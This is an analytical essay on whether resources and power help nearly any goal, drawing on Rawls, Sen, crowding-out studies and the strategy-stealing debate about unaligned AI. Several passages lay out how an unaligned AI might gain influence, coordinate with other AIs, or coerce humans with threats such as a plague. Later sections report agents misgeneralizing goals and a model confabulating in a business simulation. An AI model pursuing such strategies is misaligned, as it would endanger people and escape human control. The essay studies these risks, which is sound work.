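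By this standard, Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is not quite a side constraint. He writes that he might bend his scruples now and then, though he would not throw them aside even for a great gain. But if a scruple can bend, a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the forest agent thinks a robbery is as bad as losing 1,000 hectares, it will rob a bank to save 1,001. Thorstad describes a similar danger, *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of progress outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A satiable goal can protect against swamping, because an agent that wants only 500 hectares never has enough to gain, but a side constraint protects against it however large the goal is.

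An agent that is absolutely forbidden to rob can still work for wages, so money remains as useful to it as before. Money loses its use only if the agent objects to having it. Francis of Assisi's rule of 1223 told his friars not to accept money, either themselves or through anyone else. But the order needed buildings and books as it grew, and in 1245 Pope Innocent IV took ownership of what the friars used. John XXII gave the ownership back in 1322, partly because he thought it absurd that one person could own the bread another eats. So for most of a century, friars who refused to own anything still benefited from having a rich owner hold property for them.

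Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich dies disgraced. This objection to riches hardly limited him, because it allows a man to become very rich if he gives the money away before he dies.

### Is aversion to power as likely as attraction to it?

Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, and that if this dislike can be arbitrarily strong, nobody can be certain that the agent will choose a more powerful position. But he suggests that, for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. These possibilities cancel out, so agents might still be more likely than not to seek power because it is useful.

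Suppose that power is worth 1 to an agent as a means, and that the value it places on power for its own sake is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. The agent takes the power if that second value is above −1, which has a probability of 55%. If the second value ranges only from −2 to 2, the probability is 75%. So when an agent is as likely to like power as to dislike it, we can still predict that it will probably take power, but the prediction is much weaker if its feelings can be strong.

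Laws and moral codes contain many rules against particular ways of getting resources, such as theft, fraud and extortion, and almost none that require these acts. An agent that people design, or train on what people have written, will probably pick up some of this imbalance. The symmetry seems right for someone who knows nothing, since they have no logical reason to expect a ban on robbing banks rather than a duty to rob them. But hardly anyone who asks what an agent will do knows that little.

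There is a little evidence that language models have such goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it said no and gave moral reasons. An answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, and training that rewards gathering resources could instead create a preference for it. Neither possibility undermines Tarsney's argument, because he does not say that real agents' goals are random and he allows that future agents may predictably be disinclined to seek power.

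I also doubt that symmetric attitudes lead to symmetric plans.

 

Refusing one step can block an agent's whole plan, whereas enjoying one step only gives the agent a reason to take that step. Suppose a plan for gaining power has 20 steps, and for each step there is a 5% chance that the agent refuses it on principle and a 5% chance that the agent enjoys it. Only 36% of agents can then carry out the plan as it stands. The others need another route, which they may well find. This problem affects long plans of every kind, but taking control of a large part of the world would probably require a long plan.

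### Goals that gathering uses up

In 1963 a volcanic eruption created an island, Surtsey, off the south coast of Iceland. Iceland has kept nearly everyone off it since 1965, so that scientists can watch plants and animals colonise bare rock. The scientists' own visits risk disturbing that process. A tomato plant once sprouted where a visitor had relieved himself, and they had to remove it.

An agent that wanted the island of Surtsey to stay untouched would have very little use for more helicopters there. It could still pay for patrol boats offshore, built with steel from anywhere else. Such a goal protects one place, but the agent can still gather resources everywhere else. A goal would discourage gathering resources in general only if it covered everything the agent might gather them from, such as a goal of leaving the whole Earth as it is.

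Using little energy is a goal of this broader sort. Suppose an agent has to pump a village's water for ten years with as little energy as possible, counting everything it does. The old pump would use 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or 10,000 in all. A better pump takes 2,000 to make and uses 600 a year, for a total of 8,000, so the agent should make it. With a workshop, the agent could make a pump that uses only 400 a year. But if the workshop and that pump take 5,000 to build, the total is 9,000, and the agent should stop at the first new pump. Building a solar farm would not help either, because the agent's goal is to use less energy, not to have more. Models in which extra resources can never hurt leave out goals like this one.

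Gathering resources takes time, but some small acquisitions would still get Gallow's milk agent the milk sooner. For example, the trip might take 20 minutes on foot and eight by bicycle. If the agent can borrow a bicycle in five minutes, the milk arrives after 13. A motorcycle that makes the trip in four minutes but takes 15 to collect would bring the milk after 19, which is later than with the bicycle.

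If the agent already had the motorcycle outside, the milk would arrive in four minutes. Wealth would therefore help with this goal, but it is hardly worth pursuing. An agent told to bring milk every morning has more reason to collect a motorcycle, because it would also save time on later mornings.

### When payment changes the thing bought

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that trust was hard to buy. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), he wrote that if you have to buy it, you "already have some doubts about what you've bought". Suppose the forest agent pays a warden $1,000 to be loyal. It now knows that the warden's loyalty is for sale, and a logger may offer $1,100. The agent could hold back part of the wages until the end of the year, or pay someone else to inspect the trees. These arrangements cost money, but they protect the forest without trust. They don't help an agent whose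 final goal is for people to trust one another.

Payment might also drive out goodwill that people would have given for nothing. The best-known test comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. They recorded how often parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres, which they had chosen at random, began to charge ten shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was as follows:

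| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The title suggests that parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse, and that once there was a fine, they saw a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also give another explanation. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. From the small fine, they learned that nothing worse was likely. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents still knew this. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot rule out either account, and they expect that a large enough fine would work.

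Some economists doubt the data. Econlib, an economics website, quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's complaint that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes Nick Brown's suspicion that the number of children in each centre never seems to change. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure for each centre, which may not be a weekly count.

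In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) report repeating the study at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the fine, and rose further when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. This answers part of the criticism, although Gneezy and Rustichini give only a few pages and promise a fuller analysis.

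The opposite happened in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pick-ups at the town's 32 leisure centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced fines. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town stressed the trouble that lateness caused its staff. The fine rose with the delay and with the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these features mattered, or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. But the threat of exclusion fits the idea that parents in Haifa were responding to information, because parents in Asnières knew they could face something worse than a fine.

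### Paying neighbours to accept a nuisance

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect when they asked Swiss residents about a store for nuclear waste near their homes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the figures from their 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*. Among 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the store, but only 24.6% were willing when asked to suppose that parliament would also pay them every year. In another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The payments were hypothetical, and people who hear the same question twice may wonder what the researchers mean by changing it.

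Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, randomly split about 7,000 German households into groups to avoid repeating the question. Each household imagined a referendum on new power lines nearby. Offering each household €100, €250 or €500 a year lowered support, while offering the same amounts to the community had no clear effect. Either the money weakened people's wish to do their part for the country's energy supply, or it led them to conclude that the lines must be worse than they had thought.

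Simora and colleagues use a model that shows when an offer backfires. A resident chooses a level of support, *s*, to maximise

*p*(*s*) × (*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*).

Here *p*(*s*) is the chance that the line goes ahead, *b* the resident's benefit from it, *e* the harm, *r* the payment, *m* the satisfaction of having done one's part, and *c* the effort of giving support. One more euro makes extra support more attractive by *p*′(*s*), the amount by which that support raises the chance of getting the euro. The additional euro may also reduce the satisfaction that extra support brings, and if this reduction is larger than *p*′(*s*), a higher offer lowers support.

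In a referendum *p*′(*s*) is tiny, because one vote almost never decides the result. Even a slight loss of civic satisfaction can therefore outweigh the money. In an ordinary sale the seller is certain to be paid, so the same loss would matter much less. Payment may therefore backfire less often elsewhere than surveys about referendums suggest.

Other evidence is more favourable to paying. In a randomised choice experiment reported in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) found that economic incentives made people readier to accept the costs of nuclear power as well as its advantages. In the 2024 journal version, Bonev and colleagues conclude that a local referendum combined with payments could solve the problem of where to put the waste. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for blood donors and found that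 18 of the 19 rewards had increased donations.

The size of a payment also matters. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave people 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each right answer did worse than people who were offered no payment for answers, and worse than those who earned one or three shekels. So a small payment can worsen performance even when increasing that payment would improve it.

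An agent that knows this can either pay well or pay nothing, so being rich does it no harm. But it does worse if everyone knows it is rich, because villagers who would have watched the forest for free may then expect wages and feel insulted if asked to help without pay.

### States that effort drives away

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes *states that are essentially by-products*, which come about only through actions people take for other reasons. Trying to bring them about directly gets in the way. For example, someone who makes an effort to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who sets out to be spontaneous is following a plan and so isn't being spontaneous.

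More resources can make the effort worse. In 2017 the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients who had become so anxious about their sleep tracker data that pursuing perfect sleep seemed to add to their insomnia. Three cases are too few to establish how common this is, but Elster's account would predict the mechanism.

One reply is that people can buy indirect ways to reach such goals. A poor sleeper can pay for a quieter bedroom, a pill, or a therapist who tells her to lie in bed and try to stay awake. None of these requires her to will herself to sleep. Elster discusses such techniques, and the reply seems to succeed for sleep.

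Using resources to bring about a state works less well when the state depends on how it came about. Some travel companies sell holidays without telling the customer where she is going until she reaches the airport. She gets a real surprise, because she can plan to be surprised without knowing what the surprise will be. But the holiday is not spontaneous, since she booked it in advance. A friend who turned up with two tickets could have given her a spontaneous holiday. If she had asked him to do this and then forgotten asking, the trip might feel spontaneous, but whether it would be spontaneous depends on exactly what she wanted.

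The obstacle is the agent's attention to its own state, so it disappears when the goal concerns someone else's state. For example, a parent who wants a child to play spontaneously can buy a sandpit and leave the child alone with it.

### Means that turn into ends

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the sociologist Georg Simmel calls money the most extreme example of a means that becomes an end. To carry out any long plan, people have to concentrate on the current step, and they lose sight of its purpose. Money is a step toward so many purposes that people concentrate on it more often than on anything else. For Simmel's miser, money has fully become an end. He enjoys the power to buy anything, and he would lose that power by spending the money.

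Robert Michels described the same thing happening with influence in *Political Parties* (1911). He argued that socialist parties had built large organisations to change society, but that their leaders then avoided risks that might have endangered those organisations.

An experiment suggests that people can gather too much even over a few minutes. In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues let people listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with a harsh noise to earn chocolates, which they could eat only before leaving. Those who could earn quickly collected, on average, more than twice as many as they ate. They may have misjudged their appetites or continued out of habit. Neither would mean that they had come to value uneaten chocolates for their own sake, so the experiment supports only the first part of Simmel's account, in which people forget their purpose.

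The risk of such a change gives an agent a reason to stop gathering resources sooner. Suppose a woman has 30 years to protect a forest and owns a business that grows by 10% a year. By the earlier rule for deadlines, she should build up the business for 20 years and spend the last ten on the forest. But suppose each year in business brings a 3% chance that she comes to care only about the business, and this risk ends once she starts on the forest. The risk cuts her effective growth rate to 7%, so she should switch to the forest after about 16 years.

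She would have to see the danger in advance, because once she has changed she will not think anything has gone wrong. She could also sign the profits over to a trust with a fixed purpose, so that the trees would not be harmed if her goals changed.

Gallow describes an odder case, in which an agent best serves her goal by losing it. She wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each press of the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and each press of the right button changes her back. She should still press the left button, because avoiding it would preserve her goal but result in no left presses at all.

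Whether machines go through anything like Simmel's process is a separate question, but one simple AI agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting the keys instead.

### Why counting goals does not settle the matter

Nearly everyone has some limits on how they will pursue their goals, but few people have a final goal that more resources of every kind would set back. When gaining or using resources does harm a goal, most of the harm comes from a particular way of acquiring them or a particular use of them. But these observations are only about people, and the convergence thesis is supposed to cover almost any goal.

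We cannot find the share of all possible goals that gaining resources would defeat by counting them. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the one and infinitely many favour the other. Any goal that wealth would serve can be paired with a goal that wealth defeats, by adding a dislike of being wealthy that is strong enough to outweigh the benefit. The reverse pairing also works, so neither group is larger.

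Assigning probabilities to goals gives a definite answer, but it depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a rich agent can decide whether a forest stands or falls, while a poor agent must leave it to a coin toss. If the list of outcomes contains only "stands" and "falls", every agent with a preference would rather be rich.

Suppose the list also records whether the agent ends up rich or poor, which makes four outcomes, and the agent's value for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being rich is worth the better of two of these numbers, and being poor is worth the average of the other two. Being rich is then the better position for 17 out of 24 agents, or about 71%, and it defeats the goals of the other 29%. If a rich agent can give its money away after deciding about the forest, all four outcomes are open to it and the figure returns to 100%. But the figure falls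 again if the list records how the agent got the money, because giving the money away doesn't change how the agent got it.

None of these lists is the correct one. Similarly, Tarsney's choice between the veto and the boost could not be settled in general without knowing which goals were common. To find out how often gathering resources would defeat an agent's goals, we have to look at where those goals came from.

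## Whether generic means favour some goals over others

Even if resources help with nearly every goal people have, they may help with some far more than with others. If so, the strongest version of the claim, that money, compute and influence serve all goals about equally, would be false. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether equal resources are fair to people with different goals. AI researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a group's share of the world's resources predicts its share of influence over the future, regardless of its goals.

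### Goods that any rational person wants

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Behind this *veil of ignorance*, people don't know their class, their talents or even what they want from life, so they can't pick principles to suit their own goals. Rawls has them compare shares of *primary goods* instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he first described these as goods that any rational person should want, whatever their plan of life. They include rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

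Tarsney and Rawls both use ignorance of the goal to support a preference for more means over fewer. In Tarsney's argument, an observer doesn't know the agent's goal, while in Rawls's, the people choosing don't know their own.

Primary goods are not quite the same as generic means. Rawls uses "powers" to mean those that belong to an office, such as a judge's power to pass sentence, and not influence in general. The people behind the veil feel no envy and care only about how much they themselves have, so the argument leaves out positional goods. Income and wealth come closest to generic means, and they drew much of the criticism.

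### The sailor and the villager

Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are not equally useful for every idea of a good life. They help with plans that individuals can carry out alone, but much less with lives that depend on a particular kind of society. Suppose one woman wants to sail round the world and another wants to live in a village where everyone farms the land together. If everybody's income doubles, the sailor can buy a better boat, but some of the villager's neighbours will buy their own tractors and stop sharing.

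Rawls had pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share. This works for a hermit, who can give his money away, but the villager can refuse only her own share, not her neighbours'. Adina Schwartz pressed a similar objection in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). As the philosopher Adrian Piper summarises it in the chapter *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, if people behind the veil prefer more primary goods to fewer, they will help to create a society that prefers more wealth to less, which someone who then discovers she is a socialist could not accept. Michael Teitelman had made a related complaint in *The Limits of Individualism* (1972).

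The economist Richard Musgrave found a bias in the other direction. If a society judges how well off people are by their income, someone who chooses to work very little looks poor and pays little tax, despite having plenty of free time. Rawls's principles would therefore favour recluses and scholars over people who want things that cost money. Rawls later suggested counting leisure as a primary good, so that people who surf all day would have to support themselves.

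In a 1982 essay, Rawls insisted that income and wealth be understood broadly, as means with an exchange value that help directly or indirectly with a wide range of ends. In this sense a monastery uses wealth just as a business does, even if no monk owns anything. This works as a reply to critics who think of wealth as private luxury, but it doesn't solve the villager's problem, because the neighbours can still buy tractors.

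His more important reply, in the same essay, was to redefine primary goods as what citizens need to develop and use two *moral powers*: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good life. He wrote that a survey of the goals people usually have can't settle which goods are primary. Under this definition, primary goods only have to serve a wide enough range of worthwhile lives. Rawls didn't think a society should help people advance their goals whatever those were, since some may want to oppress others for its own sake.

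Rawls denied, in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), that his theory was arbitrarily biased towards individualism. But he accepted that no just society could give every way of life the same chance of attracting followers. In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), he had suggested that if a way of life can't survive where everyone is equally free, people should ask whether its disappearance is a loss.

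This may be a good answer about justice, but in giving it Rawls concedes most of what Nagel said about resources. He states that a person's share of primary goods does not measure how far that person advances their ends. In his example, two people have equal incomes, but one is happy with a plain diet that includes beans, while the other is miserable without fine wine and rare delicacies. Rawls holds people responsible for their tastes, so the wine lover has no claim to extra money. Whether or not that is fair, a dollar brings the bean eater much closer to what he wants than it brings the wine lover.

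### The same money and the same goal

Two people who want the same thing can get unequal results from equal resources. The economist Amartya Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that primary goods would measure people's advantages well if people were very similar, but their needs vary with health, climate, place, working conditions and body size.

Writers who follow Sen use the term *conversion factors* for the conditions that determine whether a person can turn means into something like being well nourished or able to travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions. Suppose two women each have $1,000 to spend on getting around town. One buys a bicycle and goes wherever she likes. The other can't walk, and the powered wheelchair she needs costs $5,000. Buses with ramps would let her travel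 for a few dollars, but if the town has steep hills and icy pavements, even the wheelchair may not be enough.

So the conversion rate depends on the agent and its surroundings as well as on the means and the goal. The shops that refuse to sell to AI agents are one sociopolitical factor in those surroundings. In *Justice: Means versus Freedoms* (1990), Sen distinguished this variation between individuals from the variation between goals that concerned Nagel. An observer who knows only how much money an agent has can't account for either kind of variation.

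Rawls took the point about disability seriously. He assumed that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range, but he hoped to extend the theory to harder cases later, and he wrote in 1982 that Sen's idea might be an essential complement for people with special medical needs. Sen thinks variation in ability is too widespread to set aside.

Sen would measure *capabilities*, the things a person can actually do or be, instead of means. A set of capabilities is a little like Tarsney's set of available lotteries, and two such sets are just as hard to compare when neither contains the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes Sen's theory as deliberately incomplete, and some critics object to this. Incompleteness seems acceptable in exchange for openness about goals, since any formula that gave each capability a fixed weight would favour the people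 who most wanted the heavily weighted ones.

### One per cent of the resources, one per cent of the future

In 2019 Christiano discussed a world in which humans control 99% of resources and *unaligned* AI, which pursues goals that people didn't intend, controls 1%. The AI may know exactly what it wants from the distant future, while humans do not. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

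The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had shown that humans with 99 times the AI's resources can expect 99% of the total influence if they gain it as effectively as the AI does. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as effective as the AI, all 100 players are in the same position and each can expect 1% of the total. Taylor's proofs cover *unit-sum games*, in which the players' shares always add up to the same amount. Even there they need further assumptions, for example about what a coalition knows of the other players' strategies.

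The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any move, then act as if she were second and use it herself. The proof requires that an extra move never hurts, so it fails for chess, where a player sometimes loses only because she has to move. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made a similar assumption about extra resources.

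A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a slow gunfighter who plans to steal a fast opponent's strategy of shooting first, and dies before he can use it. Another replied that the assumption concerns only which strategies are available at the start. Humans with capable, well-aligned AI of their own would look for good strategies by the same methods as the unaligned AI, and Christiano doesn't expect them to watch it and copy what it does. This is fair, but the gunfight still illustrates the real danger that a small group planning in secret to kill everyone else may strike before a much larger group knows it has an opponent.

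An agent can match a rival most easily when the rival's strategy is simply to gather resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned one can make the same trades and pay the profits into a different bank account. Influence is harder to match. An agent may gain it by working mainly with others who share its values, and another agent can do the same only if its own values are at least as common. A parliament with obscure rules may allow a clever manoeuvre that advances one cause and has no equivalent for any other.

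### Goals that make influence easier to gain

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may be unable to align AI. If every very capable AI pursued paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. A milder version of the problem favours goals that are easy to check, for the same reason that compute does. If developers can train an AI to raise next quarter's profits, but not to pursue what its users would want after long reflection, people who care about profits gain an advantage. Large organisations may likewise work better when they pursue short-term, measurable targets.

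Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. Several AI systems whose goals fit into a few lines of code could agree on an explicit compromise and then act as one. Humans who don't yet know what they want would have to set up an institution to govern whatever they produced together. Suppose the AIs start with 1% of all resources, and better coordination lets their resources grow by 6% a year while everyone else's grow by 5%. After a century the AIs would hold about 2.5%, and after five centuries more than half. Christiano expects the real difference to be small, because people have reasonable ways of sharing control over things they own jointly.

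Christiano is less worried about people's wish to enjoy some of their resources now. If an AI holds 1% of resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending. He calls this a one-time advantage, part of which the majority might recover by taxing savers. That may be too optimistic if humans keep consuming, because whoever reinvests more will usually also grow faster.

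A cause that is easy to explain also has an advantage in persuading people. People might find "make the universe as complex as possible" easier to adopt than some subtler set of values, and supporters of the subtler values couldn't get the same results by giving similar speeches. Christiano credits this point to the computer engineer Wei Dai, who became the most persistent critic of the assumption.

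Threats favour agents that have less to lose. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and the remaining 1% want another. The minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't improve its position with the same threat, since it already holds almost everything the threat would destroy. Humans need food, clean air and one another's company, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with a plague that wouldn't hurt it. But machines need power stations and chip factories, which humans could attack. Christiano has no firm view on how much such bargaining matters but could imagine it being a big deal.

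An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives has a related advantage, because it can use productive technologies that more cautious agents avoid. Christiano doubts this matters much. He thinks causing human extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident, so the people to worry about are those who want extinction.

Dai also points to methods that humans could copy but would refuse to use. The most efficient way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of simulated minds that suffer. An agent with a side constraint against cruelty would have to use a slower method. An unaligned AI might even choose a method because it is cruel, to stop humane rivals from copying it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

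### Planning without a goal

Dai's main objection in the discussion that followed was that an AI that serves humans can't search for a strategy the way an unaligned AI does, because it has no definite goal to plan for. Christiano replied that it could look for a strategy that is useful for a wide variety of long-term goals, and that knowing about its users should only improve that strategy. He explained that this assumes people can translate good plans for having a long-term impact into plans for gaining flexible influence.

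The users might fail to notice that something is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that if the users expect other agents' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI that serves them will go after those resources too. Dai compared the users' position to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is getting better squares but be unable to do anything about it except hand every decision to another program that plays only to win.

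The chess comparison seems fair for influence but not for money. A good square is valuable only because it helps a player win, and a player who can't follow the plan can't see its value. Everyone can see what money is worth, so a user can tell when a rival is getting more of it. Christiano's answer therefore works best for the most fungible means.

Dai also noticed that people, including himself, mix up the claim that humans could gain as much flexible influence as the AI with the claim that this would lead to a good future. The second claim also depends on what humans can turn their influence into. For example, they might clear an old forest for solar panels to match a rival, then decide after a century of reflection that they had wanted the forest. Dai raised this kind of problem but set it aside because Christiano had elsewhere suggested that humans would settle such questions before using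 most of the universe's resources. This is less reassuring about irreplaceable things on Earth than about distant galaxies.

### When the total is not fixed

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai presents a game in which a player loses because it is less willing to risk ruin. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3, and both value ruin, in which nobody wins, at 0. A values a win by B at 2, but B values a win by A at 0.

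A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruin. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If both pass, a coin toss decides who wins.

If A passes, B will press, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to B and the coin toss only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

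A loses because its goals are partly compatible with its opponent's, while B's are not. If A placed no value on a win by B, it would press the button and win 60% of the time. If both players had A's preferences, each would pass and accept the coin toss, which is worth 2.5 to each of them, and there would be no risk of ruin. Both players have the same buttons, but pressing would be worse for A than giving up.

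Dai's explanation is that the game is not unit-sum, since ruin leaves less for everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the real situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about the distant future. Such people mainly want resources in space, and little that happens on Earth would change the total amount. He allows a few exceptions, such as a physical catastrophe that destroys space itself.

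Dai disagrees about space, citing Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and use up some of it in a Tullock contest for shares of a second. Each uses up a quarter of a galaxy and wins half of the second, ending up with 0.75 of a galaxy. Each could have had a whole galaxy if neither had used up anything in the contest.

By itself this doesn't refute the claim about shares, since both players waste the same amount and finish equal. But suppose one player places no value on the half a galaxy it already has and wants only as much of the new one as possible. It burns everything it has. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it only 29% of the new one. The other player ends up with about 0.59 of a galaxy and the first with 0.71, although they started with equal resources and differed only in their goals.

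Greenblatt thinks that such "locust-like" goals are unlikely and that the players could negotiate. He also suspects that real colonists would use only a small fraction of their resources, because a little energy can send a great many probes at close to the speed of light. Extra speed certainly saves little time for the energy it takes. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe that travels a billion light years at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about nine million years before one at 99%, but needs three and a half times the energy. Going to 99.99% saves less than another million years. Dai replied that a player could send more ships instead of faster ones. Nobody in the exchange settled how much of either would be worth doing.

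Negotiation may not restore equal shares either. In Dai's first game, B gets everything because it could credibly have pressed the button, even though nobody ends up taking any risk and no other outcome would be better for both players. Dai also mentions wars that destroy resources, and physical processes that might extract more value from a large mass than from the same mass in separate pieces. If size brought such an advantage, 99 small groups couldn't do as well as one large one, but the advantage would go to whichever group was largest, whatever its goal.

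Another participant defended strategy-stealing as a way of organising the question, arguing that people who mention it rarely assume it is true and instead want to know why it fails in a given situation and by how much. The participant added that only about two of Christiano's eleven failures involve games that aren't unit-sum. Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to serve as a starting point. That seems reasonable for trading and building data centres, but much less convincing where agents can threaten one another, because there the exceptions may decide the outcome.

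### Fair shares and fair contests

Rawls had an easier task than Christiano. He wanted a fair way to divide resources, so he could ignore how well each person's goals did afterwards and hold people responsible for having goals that take more resources to achieve. Someone who wants to predict who will shape the future has to account for how well each person's goals do.

Rawls could also rely on institutions to regulate how people gain resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one purpose of his veil of ignorance was to stop the rich and powerful from using their "threat advantage" to get better terms. His citizens then live under laws that forbid theft and extortion. Even lawful earning is not neutral, as the objection about leisure shows, since an hour at work is a greater loss to somebody whose goal needs that hour. But most of the biases on Christiano's list concern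 what agents do to gain influence when no authority can restrain them.

An agent's success at gathering resources may reflect what its goals allow as well as its skill. If two equally skilled agents start with the same resources and one finishes with twice as much, the richer agent may have been willing to do things that the other's goals ruled out. If only the richer agent used extortion, enforcing a law against it would narrow the gap without changing either agent's skill.

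## Tests of AI agents that gather and spend resources

When a rich person or company succeeds, it is hard to tell whether wealth, skill or a lack of scruples was responsible. Experiments with AI agents can help separate these causes, because researchers choose the agent's goal, its starting resources and the rules.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to navigate mazes that contained keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned the agent a reward, but collecting keys earned it nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let the agent open another chest. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

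There it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although only half the keys could be of any use. The detours delayed its rewards. Occasionally it did worse. The screen showed the keys it was carrying in one corner, and the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures while chests stayed shut. (Thorstad describes the agent as ignoring the chests, which is a little strong, since it abandoned them only occasionally.)

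The agent collected keys as well as before, but a smaller share of them could be used to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses the game, and some of its mazes have ten keys and three chests, so only three keys can be used. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it found them more often than it opened chests, which gave it more frequent signs of progress. Pursuing keys had earned high rewards in the training mazes.

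*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, improving its predictions can make matters worse. For example, a better map of the maze would help this agent find the surplus keys.

The experiment shows that an agent can remain skilled at gathering after gathering stops being useful, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. The agent was a small network trained on one game, and Langosco and colleagues described its behaviour without scoring it. In another of their games, changing just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced a similar mistake.

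### Profits in a simulated business

Language models can explain why surplus keys are useless, so a test of their skill with resources has to be harder than that. In the best-known tests, a model runs a vending machine. In one run of the original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the daily charges continued, it complained of "unauthorized fees". In its best run, the same model managed the machine well.

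Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year, and scores it only on its bank balance at the end. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business. The test ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

Scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, gives these averages, along with the fees for running each model:

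| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

An older model, Grok 4.3, finished with $35. Astra cost $706 more in fees than Sol and finished with about $1,087 more in the bank, while Opus 5.5 cost more than Sol and earned much less. Because these are different models, the figures don't measure what any one of them would gain from more compute.

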